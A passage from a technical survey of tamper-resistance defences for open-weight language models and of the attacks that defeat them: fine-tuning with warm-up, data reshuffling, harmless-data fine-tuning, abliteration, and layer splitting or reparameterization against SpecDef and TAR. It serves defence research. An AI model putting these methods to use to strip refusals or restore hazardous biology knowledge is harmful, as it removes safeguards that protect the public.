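| 64 | 47% | 27% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 99.3% |

A developer who simulates 64 steps of fine-tuning sees a large benefit from the defence, but that benefit has almost disappeared by step 1,000. To hold the attacker to 47% after 1,000 steps, the defence would have to make each step about 16 times less effective. The attacker could offset much of that by using a higher learning rate.

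The shortcut ignores how much of a change to the starting point survives the attack. If H is a simple bowl with one weight, a 1% step has a curvature factor of 0.99. Moving the starting point by 1 then moves the end of a 64-step attack by 0.53 and the end of a 1,000-step attack by 0.00004. The shortcut treats both as 1. With one weight, this error affects only the size of the gradient, but with many weights it also affects the direction. The attack quickly undoes changes along directions in which H curves steeply, but the shortcut gives them as much importance as changes that will last.

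Real loss surfaces are more complicated than a simple bowl, and a defence that put the model on a long, nearly flat stretch of the harmful loss could delay an attacker for much longer than it was trained to. Only experiments can show how far the protection extends.

### Four kinds of training objective

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen published defences into four templates by how each represents the future attacker. All of them start from a standard safety-training loss A, which rewards refusals on harmful prompts and good answers on ordinary ones.

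| Approach | Training loss | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Withstand bounded changes | max over δ of A(θ + δ) + λ · C(θ) | Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning |
| Remove harmful information | A(θ) − β · H(θ) + α · P(θ) | RepNoise |
| Look ahead to an attack | A(θ) + λ · R(θ′) | MLAC, TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Tie harm to loss of ability | A(θ) + Q(θ) | SEAM, SDD |

C is the loss on ordinary tasks, P measures how much useful structure remains in the model's activations on harmful text, and θ′ is the model's weights after a simulated attack. R penalises properties the developer doesn't want θ′ to have, and Q links progress on harmful answers to damage elsewhere. The coefficients α, β and λ set how much each term counts. Most of the methods try to stop the model from becoming harmful, which Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring. CTRAP, SEAM and SDD instead aim for self-destruction, so that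 an attacker who succeeds ends up with a useless model.

### Withstanding bounded changes

Sharpness-aware minimization is the closest relative of adversarial training on images. Each training step begins with a small move in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

δ = ρ · ∇A(θ) / ‖∇A(θ)‖

where ρ is the size limit. The developer then computes the gradient at θ + δ and applies it to θ. Repeating this tends to bring the model to a flat region, where small weight changes hardly raise the loss. Chongyu Fan and colleagues (2025) used this method for unlearning, replacing A with a loss that measures how well the model has forgotten, so that relearning attacks would have further to go.

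VAA concentrates the same kind of training on the examples that need it most. It starts with a trial run of harmful fine-tuning to find which safe answers the model forgets and which it keeps. It then trains the model with small adversarial weight changes, emphasizing whichever group is doing worse.

Vaccine perturbs activations instead of weights. At every layer, it adds the bounded perturbation that most disrupts the model's refusals, then trains the model to refuse anyway. The reasoning is that harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's activations, so a model that refuses despite shifted activations should keep refusing after the fine-tuning. Latent adversarial training, which Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, also perturbs activations, using a few steps of PGD. Its loss has the same form as Vaccine's, though it isn't among the fifteen defences and people mostly use it to defend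 against adversarial prompts.

When these methods fail, a weak search is a more likely cause than a small size limit. The harmful fine-tuning that Chen and colleagues measured moved a 7-billion-parameter model by a distance of only 0.071, which a modest limit could include. One uphill step in billions of dimensions finds a locally damaging direction, but hundreds of fine-tuning steps can find combinations of changes that do far more harm at the same distance. Mądry and colleagues' argument implies that training against the weaker search gives little assurance against the stronger one.

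### Turning harmful representations into noise

RepNoise, which Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to remove the information in a model that fine-tuning could use to restore harmful behavior. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests and raises its loss on harmful answers. It also trains the model so that the activations harmful text produces at each layer statistically resemble random noise from a normal distribution.

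When fine-tuning changes a layer using one harmful example, the change affects the layer's output on another in proportion to the overlap between their activations, as with the single-layer edits described earlier. If the activations are unrelated noise, the overlap is close to zero and the attacker has to teach the model each answer separately. But the attacker can also retrain the earlier layers that turn harmful text into noise. Once those layers produce meaningful activations again, the later layers are no longer protected.

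### Simulating the attack

Booster looks one step ahead. During training it takes a step of fixed length α down the harmful loss and penalises the resulting drop:

H(θ) − H(θ − α · ∇H(θ) / ‖∇H(θ)‖) ≈ α · ‖∇H(θ)‖

The approximation holds when α is small, so Booster mainly penalises the size of the harmful gradient at the released weights. A small gradient there slows the attacker's first steps but does not limit the gradient a few hundred steps later.

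MLAC, proposed by Peter Henderson and colleagues in 2023, fine-tunes a copy of the model on a harmful task for several steps, measures the copy's loss on that task along the way, and changes the original weights so that this loss stays high. The first experiments used small models that filled in missing words.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended the idea to a chat model with 8 billion parameters. Their method, TAR, begins by installing an ordinary safeguard. For hazardous knowledge, it trains the model to produce random activations on hazardous text, much as RepNoise does. It then repeats the following loop 750 times:

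1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps.
2. At regular points along that run, measure how far the copy is from behaving as the developer wants, and compute the gradient at the copy's weights.
3. Add up these gradients and apply them to the original weights, using the first-order shortcut.
4. In the same update, train the original model to keep its ordinary abilities.

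Measuring at several points lets one simulated run replace many shorter ones. The choice of loss in the second step mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded a high harmful loss, as MLAC does, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps but stayed low afterwards. They got better results by rewarding entropy, which is highest when the model assigns every possible next token the same probability. Entropy has a maximum, so training can't increase it indefinitely, and the final model kept entropy high throughout the 64 steps.

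Without a defence, Llama-3-8B-Instruct correctly answered 70.5% of multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, where guessing would give 25%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before any attack and an average of 35.2% after 26 different fine-tuning attacks. The best of the four other methods averaged 61.3%. However, an attacker cares about the most successful attack, not the average, and eight of the attacks brought the TAR model back to between 43% and 68%. The other 18 left it at 30% or below. The defence also lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated general-knowledge questions from 67.3% to 54.7%.

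The benefit was smaller for refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% of the time against the ordinary model.

TAR's protection can outlast the simulated attack. Against one fine-tuning attack on the biology safeguard, the attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps, nearly eight times the simulated length. Lengthening the simulation from 8 to 64 steps kept the loss higher and for longer. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) first reported resistance to thousands of steps, but the published version of their paper claims only hundreds, after other researchers found that results at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the training examples.

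The choice of simulated attack also matters. Some early versions of TAR failed when the attacker trained first on harmless text and then on hazardous text. Tamirisa and colleagues then added a 64-step version of this attack to the training, and the model's accuracy after the 500-step version fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. Developers can therefore patch a weakness this way, but they may have to know about it first.

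### Making a successful attack destroy the model

An attacker who removes the refusals still needs a capable model. CTRAP exploits this by simulating one step of harmful fine-tuning during training and teaching the model to output a fixed error token in ordinary conversations after that step. The released model works normally, but harmful fine-tuning should push it towards the version that can only produce errors. CTRAP and TAR both use this look-ahead approach, but they train for different behaviour after the attack.

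SEAM doesn't simulate an attack. It trains the gradients of the harmful loss H and the ordinary loss C to point in opposite directions. A small harmful fine-tuning step changes the ordinary loss by about

−η · ∇C · ∇H

If the two gradients are opposed, their product is negative and the ordinary loss rises. SEAM also trains the model to refuse and raises its harmful loss. The formula applies at the weights where the gradients are opposed, but the attacker moves away from those weights with every step.

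SDD relies on training data that teaches the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent, high-quality text about something else. An attacker has to undo this training to get useful harmful answers, and doing so is meant to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

### A longer attack on six defences

All of these methods protect a model against a limited attacker, and none can control what an attacker does after the model is released. Zloczower and colleagues therefore tested what happens when the attacker keeps training. They applied Vaccine, VAA, sharpness-aware unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD to each of four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B.

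They then fine-tuned every model with rank-16 LoRA on 9,000 harmful requests and answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset, for three passes through the data (3,375 steps). They ran each attack at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. At 21 points in each run, they sent the model 1,000 new harmful requests and scored its answers with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 for a useless answer to 1 for full compliance. They also tested its general ability on 600 multiple-choice questions.

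In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average, but the rise ranged from 0.022 to 0.520, so the defences did not fail equally in every run. At the highest learning rate, the six defended versions of Llama-3.1 finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended version at 0.528, so the defences made almost no difference to this model's final score. They usually did not delay the rise in harmfulness much either. In most runs it happened during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

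Some attacks did damage the model. These results are all from the highest learning rate:

| Model and defence | Harmfulness after the attack | Ability at release | Ability after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 with Vaccine | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| Zephyr with CTRAP | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| Qwen3 with VAA | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| Zephyr with VAA | At most 0.069 throughout | 0.425 | 0.378 |

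Attacking Llama-2 trained with Vaccine produced a model that was both more harmful and more capable than the released one. CTRAP is meant to make a model collapse, but when Zephyr trained with it was attacked, the model lost about an eighth of its measured ability. VAA did better on Qwen3, where harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell as the model's ability dropped to roughly chance.

The only clear success was VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. But the defended model scored only 0.425 on general ability at release, compared with 0.664 for the ordinary Zephyr, so it was already a good deal less useful to honest users as well as attackers. VAA failed on Llama-3.1, so its success on Zephyr may depend on something particular to that model or to the settings that Zloczower and colleagues chose for it.

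The experiment tested the defences less severely than a real attacker could, because the simulated attacker changed only the learning rate and the length of training. A real attacker could also choose different data or a method aimed at the particular defence. The experiment may also have put sharpness-aware unlearning at a disadvantage, because Fan and colleagues designed it to remove hazardous biology knowledge and Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to refusals. Its failure here is therefore weaker evidence about the original use. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with a single random seed, and they had already used the same ability questions to choose settings for four of the defences.

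The choice of defences tested matters more for the horizon problem. Of the six that Zloczower and colleagues tested, Booster and CTRAP simulate a single attack step, and the other four don't train against a simulated run at all. The study did not include MLAC or TAR, which simulate many steps, or RepNoise and SEAM. Its results show that a 3,375-step attack defeats most defences built around very short or very small attacks, but they don't show whether a defence trained against a much longer simulation would have held.

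### A longer simulated attack

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), posted in June, makes the case for longer simulations. It introduces a method called PATCHER, which alternates between two stages. In the attack stage, the developer copies the model, fine-tunes all the copy's weights on harmful answers for 300 steps, and records the total change:

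δ = attacked weights − original weights

In the defence stage, the developer holds δ fixed and trains the original model for 1,000 steps to minimise

½ · S(θ + δ) + ½ · S(θ)

where S is the loss on safe answers to harmful prompts. The model has to respond safely both as it stands and with the attacker's change added. The developer then computes a new δ and repeats the process, 15 times in all.

Reusing δ makes the long simulation practical, because the 15,000 defence steps then require only 4,500 attack steps. Running a new 300-step attack for every defence step would require 4.5 million. PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times when the two stages ran in parallel. In effect, PATCHER trains the model to withstand a weight change, as sharpness-aware methods do, but the change comes from a real fine-tuning run and has no size limit.

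PATCHER also ignores curvature, and its developers worked out how much error this causes. If the real attack has T steps and the simulated one has S₀, the relative error in the developer's gradient is at most about

η · (M₁ · T + M₂ · G · (T − S₀))

M₁ and M₂ bound the curvature of the attacker's and the developer's losses, and G bounds the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the developer's. A longer simulation shrinks the second term. The first term comes from the missing curvature and remains even when the simulated and real attacks are equally long. With η · M₁ at 0.01, as in the bowl example, the first term is 0.64 for 64 steps and 10 for 1,000. A gradient is guaranteed to point in a useful direction only if its relative error is below 1, so the theory supports the method for short attacks but gives no such guarantee for long ones.

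The experiments went well beyond what the theory covers. In the main test, the attacker fine-tuned all the weights of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters for 2,000 steps, on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. Afterwards, the PATCHER model complied fully with 18.2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. On two other sets of requests, the PATCHER model complied fully with 18.1% and 26.5%, compared with 38.8% and 58.6% for the ordinary model. Vaccine, Booster and TAR all did worse than ordinary safety training in this test, and the TAR model complied fully with 91.2% of the AdvBench requests.

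PATCHER was a weak defence with only 50 simulated steps. It improved quickly as the number rose to 300, with smaller gains after that. It also helped on larger models, but left them less secure than smaller ones. After the same attack, Llama-3-8B complied with 56.4% of the AdvBench requests with PATCHER and 90.7% without it.

These figures depend heavily on which model grades the answers. In the main results, the language model Qwen3-Max judged an average of 20.9% of answers fully compliant with PATCHER and 51.1% with ordinary safety training across the three sets of requests, a reduction of 59%. When four other language models graded the same experiment, the reduction was between 22% and 27%, mainly because they found far fewer harmful answers from the model with ordinary safety training. PATCHER came first under every judge, but its advantage may be less than half of what the main results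 indicate.

PATCHER's developers also tried attacks that differed from the simulated one. This table gives the average success rate over the three sets of requests, as judged by Qwen3-Max:

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 51.1% | 20.9% |
| General instructions instead of mathematics problems | 48.8% | 42.8% |
| A different optimizer (RMSProp) | 55.7% | 44.9% |
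| Learning rate five times higher | 79.9% | 64.4% |
| LoRA of rank 32, at the higher learning rate | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Training to prefer harmful answers to refusals, then ordinary fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.1% |

Each of these changes at least doubled the attacker's success against PATCHER, and none requires special skill. PATCHER gave no benefit against the last attack, which used direct preference optimization, a method that shows the model pairs of answers and trains it to favour one over the other. The developers acknowledge these weaknesses and suggest simulating attackers with different learning rates, optimizers and losses. The results for TAR suggest that these additions would help against the attacks they cover, but the developer would still have to choose which attacks to cover.

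Training against weight changes also gave some protection against adversarial prompts. An automated search for jailbreak text succeeded 15.0% of the time against PATCHER, 47.0% against latent adversarial training and 53.5% against ordinary safety training. Attacks in which another language model rewrites the prompt succeeded about equally often against PATCHER (53.5%) and latent adversarial training (55.0%).

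### What the two experiments leave open

PATCHER's developers found that its advantage over other methods stayed about the same when they lengthened the attack on a fixed set of examples, although the horizon problem suggests it should fade. But the defence weakened as they gave the attacker more distinct examples. They suggest that runs on a small dataset all take similar paths through weight space, which 300 simulated steps can anticipate, while larger datasets lead to more varied paths.

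If that is right, the number of training steps may matter less than the variety of the data. Zloczower and colleagues' results can't show which matters more, because most of their models became harmful during the first pass through the 9,000 examples, when every step added both training and new examples. An attack that repeated a few hundred of those examples for 3,375 steps would separate the two explanations.

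PATCHER has also not been tested against an attack of that size. The attack in its main test used about 1,600 harmful training examples, counting repeats, whereas Zloczower and colleagues used 27,000, with 45 times as many distinct examples. PATCHER's developers also started with base models and gave them their only safety training, while Zloczower and colleagues started with finished chat models. A fair test would apply PATCHER to the same chat models and attack them with the full 9,000 examples at several learning rates, measuring harmfulness and general ability throughout.

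## Defences that disrupt the attacker's gradients

PGD and fine-tuning both depend on gradients. If a defence makes the gradients zero, random or enormous, the attack can fail even though a successful change to the input or the weights exists, which is called gradient masking. Image researchers came to see this as a flaw, because an attacker who understands the cause can usually get useful gradients some other way. Several defences against fine-tuning have a similar flaw, and an attacker who holds the weights has even more ways around it.

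### Gradient masking in image classifiers

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences from papers accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods withstood attackers with full knowledge of the classifier, but none offered a proof. Seven of the methods relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker. The other two methods used adversarial training, and the study did not disprove the claims made for them.

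A gradient is "shattered" when it doesn't exist or points the wrong way. Thermometer encoding, one of the seven defences, replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can get around this by running the real classifier forwards but using a smooth approximation of the step that breaks the gradient when computing the gradient. If a defence cleans up a picture and returns nearly the same picture, the attacker can treat that step as if it did nothing. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, but good enough over many steps. Thermometer encoding had kept accuracy at 50% against its developers' own attack with ε = 0.031, and an attack using approximate gradients reduced it to zero.

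Its developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy. The new attack cut this to 30%, below the 47% achieved by adversarial training alone. The developers had trained the combined model only against their own weaker attack.

Gradients are random when a defence makes random choices each time it runs, such as how to resize and pad the picture. A gradient computed for one choice is a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages over m of them:

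(1/m) · Σ ∇ₓ L(θ, tᵢ(x), y)

where each tᵢ is one random transformation. The developers of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over so many choices as computationally impossible. It lowered accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

Exploding and vanishing gradients come from long chains of computation, because backpropagation multiplies one factor for each stage. Over 50 stages, factors of 1.5 multiply to more than 600 million, and factors of 0.5 to less than a millionth of a billionth. Two of the defences ran a long repair process on each picture before classifying it. An attacker can avoid the chain by writing the picture as x = h(z), where h produces only pictures that the repair process would leave alone, and then computing gradients with respect to z. Athalye and colleagues call this reparameterization, but it rewrites the input and leaves the classifier unchanged. Against one of the two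 defences, Defense-GAN, it worked only in theory, because the real repair process was imperfect and altered pictures it should have left alone. An attack using stand-in gradients succeeded 45% of the time, so Defense-GAN is the defence that was only partly broken.

Gradient masking often leaves signs. An attacker who can see the gradients can do everything an attacker without them can, so if an attack that ignores gradients works better, the gradient attack is getting stuck. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, so if it doesn't, the attack needs improving.

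### Repeating the published attacks on TAR and RepNoise

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, looked for similar problems in two defences against fine-tuning. TAR trains against simulated attacks, and RepNoise turns a model's activations on harmful text into noise. The first version of the TAR paper claimed that the defence resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, based on 28 attacks.

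The researchers reran three of those attacks with TAR's own code, five times each, using different random seeds to change the order of the training examples. The published accuracies on hazardous-biology questions lay within the range of the new results. But the most successful of the five runs passed 60% for every attack, including two that the TAR paper had reported as complete failures. The undefended model scored about 71%.

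The original tests missed this because they never varied the order of the examples. RepNoise's code did not shuffle them, and a later step in TAR's code appears to have undone the shuffling. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples for RepNoise, the most harmful of five runs nearly matched an undefended Llama 2 at two of the three learning rates.

Attackers can repeat a failed attack and keep the best result. If one run succeeds 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

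1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

A defence that depends on an unlucky order of examples therefore adds little more than the cost of a few extra runs.

Qi and colleagues then investigated why some runs failed. In the first few steps of fine-tuning, TAR's gradients became extremely large and the attacker's loss rose sharply. The researchers suspect that the resulting updates were large enough to damage the model. They lengthened the attack's warm-up, the period in which the learning rate rises from zero, and lowered the rate gradually afterwards. The loss then fell smoothly, and the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy far more reliably with almost the same amount of computing.

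TAR's training rewards a model for staying uncertain throughout a simulated attack, and a model whose first updates become extremely large would meet that goal without losing any knowledge. The defence made some attacks harder. But warm-up is routine in training language models, so even an attacker who had never heard of TAR might use warm-up. LoRA also broke the defence, as TAR's developers had reported. Only 2 of their 28 attacks used LoRA, so this failure had little effect on the average result.

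### Knowledge that was still there

TAR and RepNoise were meant to remove harmful information from the model. Qi and colleagues proposed testing this by training the model on material that contains none of that information. If the information is gone, this training shouldn't bring it back.

TAR and RepNoise both failed against fine-tuning on harmless data. The researchers fine-tuned the TAR model only on texts that TAR's own training treats as harmless and tries to preserve, and its accuracy on hazardous biology largely recovered. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples restored much of the model's harmful behaviour. One set of examples taught the model to act as an "absolutely obedient" assistant, and another contained ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.

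The TAR result is clearer evidence than the RepNoise result about whether the model kept the harmful information. Training on harmless examples also weakens the refusals of ordinary chat models, so RepNoise's failure could partly be a loss of refusals. Even so, the model gave harmful answers after this training, so it must still have had the information they required.

An early version of TAR could be bypassed without fine-tuning. It scored no better than guessing on the standard biology test, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and let the model answer freely. TAR's developers fixed this in a new version, but that version often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. It also solved only 4.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. A low score on hazardous questions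 is hard to interpret when the model has also become this much worse at harmless tasks.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation by Jain and colleagues for why such knowledge returns so quickly. Fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and leaves them in place, so an attacker only has to undo the wrapper.

Attacks that use no gradients at all provide another test. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, applied abliteration to Llama-3.1-8B models that they had trained to refuse with either TAR or SEAM, the method that sets harmful and ordinary gradients against each other. They tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a harmful request as successful if any variant worked. They also measured the success of one variant chosen in advance:

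| Defence and test | No attack | One chosen edit | Any of 96 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, AdvBench | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 6% | 26% |

SEAM failed against abliteration because its protection depends on the attacker following the harmful gradient, which abliteration never computes. TAR did much better. A single edit had almost no effect on BeaverTails, although allowing 96 attempts still raised the success rate fivefold.

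### How curvature limits fine-tuning

TAR's exploding gradients seem to have been an unplanned result of its training. Rosati and colleagues worked out how to deliberately make fine-tuning unstable, and then how an attacker could undo the instability.

The idea is easiest to see with a single weight w and the loss ½ · c · w², where c is the curvature. The gradient is c · w, so a step of gradient descent gives

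w ← (1 − η · c) · w

If the learning rate η is above 2/c, each step overshoots zero and leaves w farther from it than before, so w grows without limit. If a model has two weights, with curvatures of 1,000,000 and 1, the attacker must use a learning rate below 0.000002 to keep the first one stable. The second weight then moves less than 0.0002% of the way to its optimum at each step, and needs about 350,000 steps to get halfway.

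Real models also have a minimum usable learning rate. Rosati and colleagues report that many language models stop learning at rates below about 0.000001, where updates become too small to have any numerical effect. If a defender can push the highest stable rate below that minimum, the attacker has no usable learning rate.

A model's weight matrices offer a way to raise the curvature. Every matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. The largest, σ₁, is the most by which the matrix can lengthen any input. In a chain of three layers with one weight each, the output is

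f = w₃ · w₂ · w₁ · x

and the second derivative with respect to w₁ and w₃ is w₂ · x. Making the middle weight larger therefore increases the curvature that involves the outer two. Rosati and colleagues proved a version for whole networks:

largest curvature ≥ σ(A) · σ₁(B) · σ(C) · cos φ₁ · cos φ₂

Here B is a weight matrix, and A and C stand for the other parts of the network that multiply it in the second derivative. The angles φ₁ and φ₂ measure how closely aligned the directions stretched by these matrices are. If those directions are perpendicular, the bound is zero and gives no guarantee, however large σ₁ is, so a defender may have to change several layers or several singular values in each.

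### SpecDef

Making a singular value a million times larger would normally ruin the model. SpecDef, the defence that Rosati and colleagues built from this theory, avoids the damage by adding a layer that cancels the change. Any matrix can be written as W = U · Σ · Vᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the directions. SpecDef replaces W with two matrices:

W₁ = U · T · Σ · Vᵀ and W₂ = U · T⁻¹ · Uᵀ

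T multiplies the chosen singular values by α, and T⁻¹ divides them by α. The product W₂ · W₁ equals W, so the outputs stay the same. If W were the number 3 and α were 1,000,000, the model would multiply by 3,000,000 and then by 0.000001. This is a reparameterization, like the change from weights (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) in the earlier small network.

The main experiments changed the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Scores on general tests moved by at most one percentage point, even with α at 1 billion. The method needs no training, and applying it to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b took less than 15 seconds.

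Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to the Llama-3.1-8B model unlearned with ELM. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning could bring this model's accuracy on hazardous biology back above 60% in 20 to 120 steps. With α at 10,000, every run at all five learning rates diverged, meaning that perplexity on ordinary text at least doubled, and accuracy ended between 17% and 20%. LoRA attacks on gpt-oss-20b also diverged in every run at this setting. Attacks using optimizers that account for curvature diverged too, once α was high enough.

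A smaller α can help the attacker, because larger gradients speed up training as long as it remains stable. At the lowest learning rate, harmful fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B took 293 steps without SpecDef and 33 with SpecDef at α = 1,000, though some of the faster runs diverged.

SpecDef also blocks legitimate fine-tuning, which is one of the main reasons people want open weights. Divergence ruins only the attacker's current copy, so they can reload the original file and look for the cause. The cause is easy to find because multiplying W₂ by W₁ gives back W, apart from rounding errors. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can merge the layers this way. They didn't try to disguise the layers because they had found an attack that doesn't depend on knowing which ones to merge.

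### Splitting a layer into factors

Suppose that an attacker faces a matrix with a huge singular value M and can't find the layer that compensates for it. They can still replace the matrix with k matrices whose product is the original, and share the stretching equally among them. Each then has a largest singular value of

M^(1/k)

With M = 1,000,000 and k = 3, each factor stretches its input by at most 100, since 100 · 100 · 100 = 1,000,000. Two factors would need 1,000 each. No split into three can have a maximum below 100, because three numbers below 100 multiply to less than a million. By the limit theorem, the same holds for a whole network: if M is the largest singular value in any of its n layers, adding at most (k − 1) · n layers can reduce every layer's largest singular value to at most M^(1/k). For k = 3, that is at most two new layers for each old one.

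Rosati and colleagues tested the attack on a Llama model with one defended layer. The table gives the multiplier left in each factor and the number of fine-tuning steps needed to pass 60% on hazardous biology:

| Layers added | α = 100,000 | α = 1,000,000 | α = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000: diverged | 1,000,000: diverged | 1,000,000,000: diverged |
| 1 | 316: 130 steps | 1,000: diverged | 31,623: diverged |
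| 2 | 46: 80 steps | 100: 100 steps | 1,000: diverged |
| 3 | 18: 30 steps | 32: 30 steps | 178: 30 steps |

Fine-tuning worked when the multiplier was 316 or less and failed at 1,000 or more. The attacker has the advantage because the number of factors grows only with the logarithm of α. When α was raised from a million to a billion, the attacker needed just one more layer.

The attack takes more memory and computation when the defender has changed every layer. On SmolLM2-360M, a small chat model, SpecDef itself raised the parameter count from about 360 million to 876 million. To undo it, the attacker had to make the defended model about 4 times larger for α = 100,000, 6 times for 1 million and 10 times for 10 million. These multiples are higher than for a single layer because moderate singular values in many layers compound. In the attack for which the researchers report memory use and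 speed, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. An ordinary gaming computer could still handle this. An attacker who recognised SpecDef's paired layers could merge them and avoid the overhead altogether.

A companion theorem explains why the attack should work on other defences that raise curvature. It assumes that the inputs have a maximum size and that the functions between layers neither stretch their inputs much nor bend sharply. Only the weight matrices can then raise the curvature without limit, so a defender who relies on high curvature has to leave large singular values in at least one of them. The proof covers simple feed-forward networks. Rosati and colleagues argue that it extends to the attention and normalization layers of language models, and that only a very unusual design would be an exception.

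The limit theorem bounds the singular values of each matrix, but curvature also depends on products of neighbouring matrices, which splitting doesn't change. In the chain of three weights, replacing w₂ = 1,000,000 with three factors of 100 leaves the second derivative for w₁ and w₃ unchanged. The evidence that fine-tuning recovers therefore comes from the experiments, not the theorem. The theorem also doesn't cover defences that work by other means, such as trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum or starting the attack far from any harmful solution. Rosati and colleagues reject these two on practical evidence rather than a general proof.

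### Reparameterization as an attack

Attackers can also use SpecDef's method. Rosati and colleagues took models protected by earlier defences, multiplied the largest singular values in 20 layers by 10, and added compensating layers to preserve the outputs. They chose attacks that had failed to raise accuracy on hazardous biology above 60% after 510 steps. After the change, the same attacks passed 60% in about 26 steps against RepNoise and 23 against RMU, an unlearning method. TAR held up better, with an average final accuracy of 51%, though some of its runs diverged.

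The undefended model also trained faster, needing 20 steps instead of 100, so much of the effect is probably the same as raising the learning rate, which had already defeated these defences. The experiment also suggests an explanation. None of the earlier defences had unusually large singular values, and in some of the runs that resisted attack, including those for RepNoise, the gradients had shrunk until the loss stopped changing. This suggests that these defences had put the model on a flat part of the harmful loss, where making the curvature somewhat sharper was enough for training to progress again. TAR's gradients, by contrast, exploded in the first steps.

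Rosati and colleagues also checked for random gradients by averaging over more training examples at each step. This made little difference to most defences. The exception was the filtered *Deep Ignorance* model. The usual attack had failed at a learning rate of 0.00001, but with averaging the model passed 60% in around 200 steps. Image researchers also defeated randomized defences by averaging, although nobody had deliberately added randomness to this model.

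*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, further challenged the case for filtering, using a reparameterization that adds no layers. A transformer's attention layers weight earlier words by multiplying the outputs of two matrices, called queries and keys. Multiplying the query matrix by α and dividing the key matrix by α leaves every product unchanged but alters fine-tuning. The query matrix's gradient becomes α times smaller while its weights become α times larger, so relative to its size it moves α² times more slowly. The key matrix moves α² times faster. With α = 8, both rates change by a factor of 64.

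The researchers fine-tuned the filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart for 293 steps on questions about hazardous biology, and tested them on those questions and on new ones:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, α = 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, α = 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

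Rescaling the filtered model removed its disadvantage on the training questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it look as resistant as the filtered one. The paper therefore concludes that filtering may give little or no resistance to tampering.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the results support. A model can memorise the answers it trains on, so the new questions measure knowledge better, and on those the rescaled filtered model remained six points behind. The experiment also compares a sped-up version of the filtered model with the unfiltered model as released, although an attacker could look for a faster version of either. Each figure is an average of only three short runs. Still, the experiment shows that the number of steps needed to break a model depends partly on how its developer happened to store the weights. Part of the filtered model's apparent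 advantage came from this rather than from missing knowledge.

The October paper also proves that removing information from a model's signals can't guarantee slow recovery of the lost ability. Suppose a layer computes W · φ(x) + b, where φ(x) is a set of features from earlier layers. If a defender sets W to zero, the layer's output is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the right answer. But the features remain, and the gradient for W depends on them directly. In one such construction, a single step of fine-tuning restores the ability.

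### Attacking the same model or an equivalent one

Attackers who change inputs and attackers who change weights can both get around bad gradients, but under different constraints. An input attacker can compute gradients from any approximation of the defended classifier f. The resulting image x′ must still be close to the original image x and fool f itself, including any random or non-differentiable steps that the defender runs.

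An attacker with the weights is free to discard the original. They can look for new weights θ*, perhaps with a different number of layers, that satisfy

f(θ*, x) = f(θ, x) for every input x

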